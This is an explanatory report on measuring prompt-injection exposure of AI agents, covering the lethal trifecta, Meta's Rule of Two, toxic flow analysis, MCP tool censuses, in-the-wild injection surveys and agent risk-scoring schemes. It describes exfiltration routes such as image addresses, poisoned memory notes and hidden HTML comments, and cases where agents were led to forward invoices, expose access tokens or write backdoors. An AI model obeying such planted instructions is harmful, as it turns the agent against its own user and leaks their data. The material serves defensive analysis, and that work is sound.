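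The test ignores the number of channels and the attack success rate. Willison distrusts filters that vendors advertise as catching 95% of attacks, because attackers can reword an instruction endlessly and 95% is too low for web security. An owner can apply the test by checking a list of the agent's tools, without attacking the agent. Willison's advice is mainly for people who combine tools themselves. Vendors have usually fixed such leaks in their own products by blocking the route by which data could leave, but they can't do that for combinations that users assemble.

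### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (October 2025) builds on the trifecta and on a similar rule for the Chromium browser. Meta advises that, until there is a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three properties within a session: (A) it can "process untrustworthy inputs", (B) it has "access to sensitive systems or private data", and (C) it can "change state or communicate externally". Changing state includes, for example, overwriting a file or making a payment.

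A session lasts as long as the agent keeps the same context, so the properties count together even if the agent uses them hours apart. If a task needs all three in one session, Meta says the agent shouldn't act on its own and needs a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation".

Meta's main example is a mail assistant that reads messages from anybody (A), searches the user's inbox (B) and sends replies (C). Its developer could remove A by showing it only mail from trusted senders, or remove B by running it in a test environment with no real mail. The developer could restrict C by letting it write only to trusted recipients, or by having a person check each draft. An assistant whose drafts are checked can still send mail, so the count excludes a property once a control makes it harmless.

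Other agents would give up different properties. Meta's travel assistant searches the web and knows the user's details, but asks before it books anything. Meta's research browser can fill in forms on any website, but runs without the user's logged-in accounts. Meta's internal coding agent can change live systems, so a filter checks who wrote each piece of data before the agent reads it.

### Turning the rules into a count

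Both rules give a yes or a no, but they also suggest a count. A triple is one untrusted source, one private store and one outbound action, which together make a route for stealing data. The office assistant has five untrusted sources. Suppose it has two private stores, the mailbox and the user's files, and two outbound actions, sending email and running code that can reach the internet:

| Change | Untrusted sources | Private stores | Outbound actions | Triples |
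|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Connect a sixth source | 6 | 2 | 2 | 24 |
| Remove one source | 4 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| Remove one private store | 5 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Remove one outbound action | 5 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Remove both outbound actions | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Removing one source eliminates a fifth of the triples, while removing one outbound action eliminates half. The owner can reach zero triples by disconnecting either all five sources or both outbound actions. Once both outbound actions are gone, a new source adds no triples, even if the owner doesn't know it exists. This is the main argument for removing outbound actions before sources.

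The opposite is true for an agent with few sources. A coding agent might read only its owner's code and one public list of bug reports but have a dozen ways to send data out. Disconnecting the bug reports would reduce its number of triples to zero.

Removing only some of the sinks can also help less than the count suggests. If the owner blocks outgoing email but still lets the assistant run code, the number of triples falls from 20 to 10, but an attacker can reword the instruction so that the assistant uploads the files. Closing a source stops every attack that would have come through it. If nine in ten planted instructions arrive by email, a ban on reading email could prevent more thefts than a ban on sending it, even though the reading ban removes only four triples and the sending ban removes ten.

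One service can also fill several roles. Completely disconnecting the mailbox removes a source, a store and an outbound action, which leaves 4 × 1 × 1 = 4 triples. The assistant would still fail Willison's test, because a single triple is enough for a theft.

### Toxic flow analysis

An agent may use its tools in any combination, and ten tools have 1,024 possible subsets, so checking combinations by hand is tedious for anyone who often installs new tools. Invariant Labs (2025), a research group within the security company Snyk, introduced toxic flow analysis to automate this checking. The software builds a graph of the sequences in which an agent might call its tools. It labels each tool by how trustworthy its output is, how sensitive its data is, and whether it could send data out. It then finds and scores the sequences that would breach security. The analysis can use the agent's configuration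 and records of what the agent has done.

Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* defines two kinds of toxic flow. A data leak flow needs a tool that returns untrusted content, a tool that exposes private data and a tool that can send data to the attacker. This combination is the lethal trifecta. A destructive flow needs only untrusted content and a tool that can do irreversible damage, such as deleting files or sending money.

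Snyk now offers the scanner as Agent Scan. It looks for agents' configuration files on a computer, connects to their MCP servers and sends the tools' names and descriptions to Snyk for analysis. It has to start a local server to read its tool descriptions, so Snyk recommends scanning unfamiliar servers in a sandbox. The scanner could mislabel a tool whose description is inaccurate. Thoughtworks' *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2025) calls the method an emerging technique, and Invariant Labs' announcement gives no error rates for it.

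### Censuses of MCP tools

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, compared what tools' descriptions suggest with what the tools can do. They collected 12,230 tools from 1,360 public MCP servers. A language model and three human reviewers sorted the tools by description, and 5,666 seemed to have at least one of the trifecta's capabilities. The researchers then ran the tools in Cursor, an AI code editor, and confirmed that 1,062 did. The other 4,604 aren't necessarily harmless, because about 30% of the servers needed accounts that were hard to get and others didn't run reliably.

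These are the confirmed capabilities:

| Capability | Tools | Share of tools | Servers | Share of servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brings in outside text | 487 | 4.0% | 128 | 9.4% |
| Reads private data | 406 | 3.3% | 155 | 11.4% |
| Sends data out | 190 | 1.6% | 96 | 7.1% |
| At least one | 1,062 | 8.7% | 370 | 27.2% |
| All three | 2 | 0.02% | 2 | 0.1% |

Tools that send data out are the least common, which fits the advice to cut sinks first. The full trifecta is very rare on a single server but much more likely across several. If an owner chose servers at random from this collection, the chance of getting all three capabilities would be under 5% with five servers, about 21% with ten and about 60% with twenty. Real owners probably need fewer servers to reach all three, because web search, file access and email are among the most useful things to connect.

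The researchers also built ten chains of three tools and attacked each one ten times, with Cursor set to run tools without asking for approval. Nine chains leaked data at least once, and 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. A chain that fetched a web page, read a local file and sent it through Gmail leaked in eight of its ten attempts. The one chain that never leaked required the agent to fetch a page, look up a work plan and put the contents into the name of a folder in a music catalogue. The researchers think that attacks work better when the tools have related purposes. Each chain is one triple, so it adds one to a plain count regardless of how often it leaked.

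The model also made a large difference. Zhao, Hou and colleagues tried the web page, file and Gmail chain with several models in five programs. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet resisted all 75 attempts, while Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked data in 53 of 75. The attacks used only three fixed wordings, so an adaptive attacker might have done better against the two resistant models.

A larger census, *How are AI agents used?* (2026), sorts about 177,000 MCP tools, mostly from GitHub, by what they let an agent do. It found that "action" tools, which alter something outside the agent, grew from 27% to 65% of usage, as estimated from downloads, between November 2024 and February 2026 (cited in *Detecting Shadow AI*, 2026). These tools roughly match the part of property C about changing state, so more agents probably have that property than before.

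Other estimates of dangerous combinations vary widely. *MCP Poses Security Risks* describes a study in which 72% of the servers tested exposed a sensitive capability, 13% accepted untrusted input and 9% did both, which is about the share expected if the two traits were unrelated. The scanner maker munio found risky combinations on about 350 servers, 46% of those it tested. The samples differ, but much of the gap between 0.1% and 46% probably comes from the definitions, since Zhao, Hou and colleagues required three confirmed capabilities on one server.

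### Harm from two capabilities

The trifecta covers only data theft. If the office assistant lost access to both private stores, it would have no triples left, but it would still have the ten open paths from its five sources to email and code, through which a planted instruction could make it send spam or run malware.

Meta added the power to change state as a property partly for this reason, and Willison welcomed the change in *Prompt injection* (2025). Meta's original diagram, however, labelled every pair of properties "safe", including the combination of untrusted input and the power to change state. Willison objected that an agent with this pair can do harm even without access to private data, and that an exception for it would make the rule less simple.

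Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers every sensitive system as well as private data. An agent without B can write and communicate only where it can't affect anything important to its user, such as in a sandbox. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

This reply answers the objection, but the count then depends on how the owner classifies each tool. A tool that deletes the user's files has both B and C, because it changes a system that matters. An agent that can read web pages and delete files therefore has all three properties. An owner who takes B to mean only private data would count only two and let the agent run unsupervised. Invariant Labs avoids this ambiguity by treating destructive flows as a separate category with two parts.

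Meta doesn't intend the rule to prevent an agent's own mistakes or the less severe results of prompt injection, such as false information in the agent's answer.

### Ways out that nobody listed

To reach zero triples, an owner has to find every outbound path, and Willison calls the possible paths "almost limitless". If an agent can load an image from the internet, it can put stolen text into the image's address, and the attacker's server will receive that text with the request. A link the user clicks can carry data in the same way.

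So a tool that opens web pages is usually an outbound action as well as a source. Counting it as both gives the office assistant 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 triples. Blocking email and code would then leave ten triples instead of zero.

Meta's travel assistant avoids this leak by opening only addresses supplied by trusted sources, never ones the agent has composed. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) assigns a control to each property for agents on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. Tool permissions limit untrusted content, access rights protect private data, and network rules restrict communication. The paper recommends blocking all outgoing network traffic by default, which also covers routes the owner hasn't thought of.

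Data can still leave through a permitted service. In the GitHub attack, the agent leaked data through GitHub, which it needed for its work. McKerchar says in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, a guide from the security company Sophos, that comprehensive limits on outgoing traffic can avoid the trifecta entirely. But a research agent can't work with a short list of permitted sites, and somebody has to update the list for every new service.

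### Memory that joins sessions

The Rule of Two applies within a session, so an agent can satisfy it in every session and still carry out an attack across two of them. Suppose the office assistant reads the web on Monday without access to private files, and saves a note that contains a planted instruction. On Tuesday it opens no outside content, but it loads the note, reads the user's files and sends email. If the owner treats the note as trusted, the assistant appears to have only properties A and C on Monday, and only B and C on Tuesday.

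mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a commentary on Meta's post, asks whether "change state" includes writing to the agent's own memory. Even if it does, Monday's session has only two properties. The owner would also have to count Tuesday's note as untrusted input. McKerchar compares a poisoned memory entry to a backdoor that opens in every session, and advises companies to log each write to memory as a security event.

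*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes a design that closes some related loopholes. A session keeps a property even after the agent gives up the tool that introduced it. Subagents inherit the properties of the agent that started them, and an agent can't clear its own record by asking for a new session. The system clears the record when it discards the agent's context, so an instruction in a saved note could still outlast the record unless the system also labels memory.

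This design would also block a sequence that Meta allows, in which an agent browses the internet with A and C, then switches permanently to reading internal systems with communication turned off. After the switch, a planted instruction could reach the private data but couldn't send it anywhere. Under the stricter design, the session would still count as having C, so the agent couldn't open the internal systems.

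### Agents that need all three

Many people want an agent that reads their private data, understands what outsiders send them and acts on it. McKerchar argues that such an agent has all three properties because its purpose requires them, not because somebody configured it badly, and that companies have abandoned trials of agents with too many restrictions. Meta admits that some popular uses don't fit the rule well, such as background processes that would be pointless if they had to stop for approval.

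Removing a property may also be harder than Meta's examples suggest. The mail assistant could read email only from trusted senders, but mbgsec asks how a developer would separate untrusted email from the rest of the inbox. The sender's address doesn't reliably show whether an email can be trusted, even if it's from a colleague.

Meta relies mainly on human approval and is studying whether other agents could provide some of the supervision. It warns that users may approve requests without reading them, and recommends using the rule in addition to ordinary security measures. McKerchar suggests approving safe, frequent actions automatically and keeping human approval for rare, irreversible ones. An agent that sends a hundred routine replies a day could then ask its user only about payments or deletions, but the owner would have to decide which replies are safe enough to send without review.

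Neither rule can rank two agents that both need all three properties. An assistant that reads one supplier's monthly price list gets the same result as one that reads a public inbox, if both can open private files and send email. To compare them, the owner still has to weight the input channels.

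## Deployed agents and the channels attackers use

A laboratory test can measure how often a model obeys an instruction planted in a calendar invitation, but the agent's owner has to look at what attackers do in practice to estimate how many people will plant one. In 2026 researchers published large searches of two public channels, web pages and GitHub, and found thousands of instructions written for AI systems. Only a small share tried to steal data or run commands.

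### Instructions on public web pages

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, then reviewed the matches to remove tutorials and news articles that only quoted them. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million, all on 285 sites. Searches of Censys and Shodan, which index servers connected to the internet, brought the total to 15,387. The extra cases don't help to estimate a rate, because the researchers retrieved only pages that already matched.

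The injections had very different purposes:

| Purpose | Injections | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Make the AI system produce garbage | 8,469 | 1,840 |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal that a visitor is a bot | 3,096 | 245 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Run a harmful command | 157 | 24 |
| Obtain secrets or the system prompt | 13 | 10 |

Some injections had several purposes, and the table omits a few small groups and 2,632 cases with no clear purpose. The share that counts as harmful depends on the definition. Commands and theft make up at most 1.1% of the total and appear on at most about one page in 8 million. Including promotion raises the share to about 11%, and including everything else the researchers call offensive, mostly garbage, raises it to as much as 68%. Garbage would be a nuisance to the office assistant's owner. Promotion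 would matter a great deal to somebody whose agent chooses products to buy.

An injection also has to reach the model. About half of these injections were in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends with a page, so a browsing tool that returns only the page's text would drop them. Khodayari and colleagues gave injected pages to 13 models to summarise. Smaller models followed the injections up to 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text, but only 0.2% to 1.1% of the time when the format kept the page's structure. Changing the browsing tool could therefore change both how many injections reach the model and how many it follows.

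Google also searched Common Crawl for prompt injections, first by matching familiar phrases, then with its Gemini model, and finally with human reviewers. Most of what it found was pranks, guidance for AI summaries, search promotion and attempts to keep AI systems away. A few injections were meant for theft or destruction, but they were crude, and many looked like experiments. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google didn't publish the number of cases, so it is hard to tell how much the danger grew.

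Searches of this kind miss attackers who use new wording, and Common Crawl leaves out most social media. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, the security company Forcepoint found live attacks by monitoring public websites directly, but it also relied on familiar phrases to identify them.

### Hidden text on GitHub

Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, first searched GitHub for phrases. Of the 123 candidates left after filtering, 116 were false alarms, including many vulnerability reports and tests that quoted attacks. They then searched for hidden text instead. GitHub doesn't display HTML comments, which are notes in a text's source, but an agent that reads the raw text receives them. The researchers extracted these comments from 142.7 million issues, pull requests (proposed code changes) and replies. Language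 models screened the comments, and people reviewed the remaining 5,251 items. The human review was necessary because only 32 of the 1,019 items that the second model had labelled as attacks were attacks.

Of the 2,281 texts found that were written for AI agents, two thirds were messages from projects to their own agents, and most of the rest restricted outside agents or told them how to write. Only 43 (1.9%) were attacks, meaning they tried to turn somebody else's agent against its owner. That is one attack per 3.3 million items, so an agent that read 10,000 random items a year would encounter one about every 330 years.

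Attackers target some projects more than others. Nineteen of the 43 attacks were in repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Nine attacks named the target agent's real tools or output fields, so the attackers had studied how the project used its agent. An agent that sorts incoming issues for a famous project therefore needs a much higher exposure estimate than the average. Within repositories, 39 attacks were in issues, four were in pull requests and none were in replies. The data on replies are incomplete, but an owner who lists a code repository as a single channel could overlook a large difference in exposure within it.

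One account posted 11 of the 43 attacks, so the number of attacks overstates the number of attackers. That account asked any agent that worked on its issues to follow it and promote its repositories. The most common goal overall was stealing passwords or access tokens, with 19 attempts.

The researchers also checked the two million repositories with the most stars for attacks in the README, the file that introduces a project to visitors. Four READMEs contained attacks, and two of those were copies in renamed repositories. A coding assistant that reads the README of a popular project therefore seems unlikely to encounter a hidden attack there.

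All these counts are probably too low because they leave out attacks in visible text, though they could also include some researchers' probes. Nakibly and Babo excluded harmless tests that were labelled as such, but kept probes that sent data to a collection service, since a real attacker could use the same service. When they replayed the 43 attacks offline against five models, one small model carried out 19% of them. No model carried out any once software had removed the HTML comments. Removing comments is an easy defence against attacks hidden in them, but it wouldn't affect an attack in visible text.

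The rate of hidden text directed at AI more than doubled in four months, from 7.0 to 15.4 per million new issues and pull requests. Much of this text was ordinary coordination, so the increase doesn't show that attacks doubled. But anyone who can comment can imitate a project's messages to its agents. Ten projects had a total of 47 hidden markers recording an approval or a skipped check, which an attacker might forge. Labelling these messages as trusted would leave a public channel out of an inventory of untrusted inputs.

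### Résumés and email

Nakibly and Babo cite a study that found injections in about 1% of résumés, roughly 600 times the rate at which they found hidden text of any kind addressed to agents on GitHub. Job applicants have an obvious motive to plant instructions and can guess that software will read what they send. An agent whose only untrusted channel is résumés may therefore encounter more planted instructions than one that reads several kinds of public page.

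Researchers have no comparable measurement for email because they can't crawl private mailboxes. Most public reports describe single campaigns, and nobody can calculate a rate from them without knowing how many messages the security company examined. The office assistant's owner would learn more by scanning a month of incoming mail for hidden text and instructions addressed to an AI, and having a person review the matches.

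### Attacks and demonstrations

A real attack shows that somebody tried a channel, even if it failed. A researcher's demonstration shows that an attack can work, even if no criminal has used it. These cases include both:

| Case | Evidence | Channel | Action sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice fraud, October 2026 | Real attack | Email | Forward a false invoice |
| Gemini CLI, July 2026 | Real attack | GitHub issue | Run a command to expose an access token |
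| Discord game bot | Real attack | Feature request relayed to GitHub | Write a backdoor into a program |
| EchoLeak, disclosed in 2025 | Demonstration | Email | Send out confidential data |
| Claude for Chrome, July 2026 | Demonstration | Another browser extension | Read mail, documents and calendar |

*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes an invoice fraud in which criminals sent financial controllers false invoices for about $88,000. The visible text was meant to persuade the person, while invisible text instructed any AI agent reading the email to forward it and its attachment to what looked like an accounts payable address. The security company Sublime Security spotted the campaign and tested the message on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in a summary, and some recognised the attack. Trent doesn't report that any victim's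 agent obeyed. The attack requires only one input channel and one tool for forwarding email, so a mail assistant with the lowest possible channel count would still be exposed.

The attack on Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, used a hidden comment in an issue that looked like an ordinary bug report. The comment contained instructions for the agent that checks for duplicate issues to use its command line to copy the project's access token to a place where a later step might reveal it. Nakibly and Babo don't report a theft. If issues are that agent's only untrusted source, it would rate as very safe by a count of channels, even though anyone with an account can write an issue and the agent can run commands.

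A careless inventory would miss the untrusted channel in the Discord case. The owner of a small game bot let it turn players' requests into GitHub issues, which a coding agent then implemented. In one request, a player hid instructions to give the player a million points and keep that part of the code secret during review. The owner's own bot posted the issue, so the channel could easily pass as trusted. The owner would have counted Discord players as a source only after tracing the text back to its first author.

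EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. According to Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026), a crafted email could make the assistant send out confidential data without the user clicking anything. Copilot can draw on mail, documents and chats, so a channel count would have flagged it, but the count would not have shown that email was the weak channel.

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, as one of four disclosures by separate research teams in about ten days. The assistant started any of nine built-in tasks when it detected a click, but didn't check that a person had clicked. Manifold Security showed that another extension could forge the click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. If the user had turned on a mode that lets Claude act without asking, this happened silently.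 The attacker chose a built-in task instead of planting text with instructions, so even a complete inventory of untrusted input channels would have missed this route.

These cases aren't a representative sample. Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov (2026), in *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, reviewed public evidence on 100 agents and found that confirmed incidents clustered in the software supply chain (connectors, packages and marketplaces). Attacks that lead from an injection to a harmful action were mostly laboratory demonstrations. An owner who prepares only for the most striking demonstrations could neglect the risk of installing a malicious connector.

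### Scores for 100 commercial agents

The same review, AIRQ, is one of the broadest attempts to score agents on the market. It rates each agent's attack surface (A), the damage a compromised agent could do (B) and its defences (D). The attack surface score combines ten factors. One factor, external data, covers email, web pages, files, messages, repositories, connected servers and marketplaces together, and has a weight of 14%. Tool execution has the largest weight, 15%, while memory has 10% and communication with other agents has 8%.

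Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction* rates each factor from 0 to 4 and adds up to 2 points for published evidence of attacks, with a maximum of 5. The attack surface score is the weighted average of these ratings, scaled to 10. Connecting a calendar to the office assistant would change this score only if it changed a factor's rating. Raising the external data rating from 3 to 4 would add 0.28 points out of 10, but if the rating was already 4, another channel would add nothing by itself. An agent with all three parts of the lethal trifecta gets at least 4.8, so even the 0.28-point increase may not show in its score. In the review, 98 of the 100 agents had all three parts, so the trifecta test separates almost none of them.

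The headline score is B × (A·D/7 + 5) / (A + 5), where B is the damage score, A is the attack surface and D is the defence score. Higher is supposed to be better. If two agents have an attack surface of 5, no defences, and damage scores of 8 and 2, their headline scores are 4.0 and 1.0. The published guidance labels 4.0 as medium risk and 1.0 as critical risk, so the agent that can do more damage gets the safer label. This happens because the score is meant to reward capability that a company can adopt, but it makes the score a poor measure of risk.

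Under the formula, an agent's headline score can also improve when its attack surface grows. For an agent with a damage score of 6 and a defence score of 10, raising the attack surface score from 5 to 6 improves the headline score from 7.29 to 7.40. An owner judging the effect of a new channel will learn more from the separate scores than from the headline score, and more still from the ratings behind them.

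The scores are based on public documents, and nobody attacked the agents to produce them. AI programs collected the documents, rated each product's default settings and checked the results. People reviewed anything the programs flagged and approved the final list. Of the agents scored, 11% were high on both attack surface and defences, and another 33% had strong defences but a smaller attack surface. Press coverage gave a different impression. The Tech Times headline says that only 11% of agents survive a hostile document, and Netskope's *89% of AI Agents Are One Bad Document Away From Being Weaponized* makes a similar claim.

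Some of the review's findings partly reflect its method. For example, Neelou and colleagues report that tool execution explains 76% of the variation in damage scores, but the ability to run code makes up a fifth of the damage score. Published attacks raise the attack surface score, so comparing the score with those same attacks would be circular. Heavily studied products can also look worse as a result, and Neelou and colleagues warn against treating a clean record as proof of safety.

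Adversa AI, which leads the project, sells security for AI agents and so has a commercial interest in the finding that most agents need more protection. All three lead authors list it as an affiliation. The report calls itself independent and vendor-neutral, and its contributors include people from NIST, Cisco and CrowdStrike. Adversa's interest doesn't make the ratings wrong. However, nobody has independently validated the method at scale, as Netskope, another security vendor, notes. A useful test would compare this year's scores with next year's attacks, allowing for how many people use each agent.

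### Scores for servers and vulnerabilities

The security company Rapid7 studied MCP servers rather than finished agents. Its researcher found code repositories that used the protocol, discarded those that wouldn't run, and examined the definitions of their tools. The study therefore describes what developers have built but doesn't identify which servers attackers can reach over the internet. It sorts capabilities into six groups, including file access, web requests, database queries and running programs, without weighting them numerically.

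Rapid7 found that arbitrary code execution was the rarest capability and that most servers were low risk individually. The danger came from combining tools, such as one that fetches web pages and one that writes files. This agrees with the census that found the full trifecta on only two of 1,360 servers. Rapid7's summary gives no sample size or frequencies and doesn't compare the servers with attacks. Rapid7 concludes that familiar security controls still work, which may well be true, but it has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells them.

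OWASP's scoring scheme, AIVSS, rates one vulnerability at a time. It starts from CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws, which runs from 0 to 10. It then adds part of the remaining distance to 10, depending on ten features of the agent:

score = (CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × F/10 × T) × M

F is the sum of the ten features, each rated 0, 0.5 or 1. The features include autonomy, tools, memory and contact with other agents, but not the number of untrusted input channels. T depends on whether anyone has exploited the flaw, and M on how strong the defences are. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually steers an assistant into giving inaccurate answers. The flaw has a CVSS score of 2.1 and an F of 6.5, which gives a final score of 7.1.

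The scheme barely distinguishes real attacks from demonstrations. T is 1.00 for a flaw that attackers are using and 0.97 for one with a working demonstration, so in that example confirmed attacks would raise the score only from 7.1 to 7.2. OWASP argues that attackers can quickly turn a published demonstration into an attack. That assumption may be prudent when deciding what to fix, but the score then gives almost no information about how often attackers use a channel.

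All ten of OWASP's worked examples score at least 7.1, and seven fall in the critical band, although only three were critical under CVSS. The examples assume weak defences, but even the strongest defences can lower a score by only a third, including a policy that blocks every harmful path from a channel. OWASP describes this limit as provisional and plans to adjust it when companies report how well their defences work.

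OWASP also warns against averaging the scores, because the gap between 5 and 6 may not reflect the same difference in harm as the gap between 9 and 10. Adding them has the same problem. If a sixth channel gave the office assistant a new vulnerability, AIVSS could rate that vulnerability but couldn't give a meaningful new total for the assistant.

OWASP is a non-profit, so it has less direct commercial interest than a security vendor. But it published v0.8 of AIVSS jointly with AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents that could benefit if companies adopt AIVSS (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). Neelou lists affiliations with both OWASP and Adversa AI, so agreement between AIVSS and AIRQ wouldn't be fully independent evidence for either.
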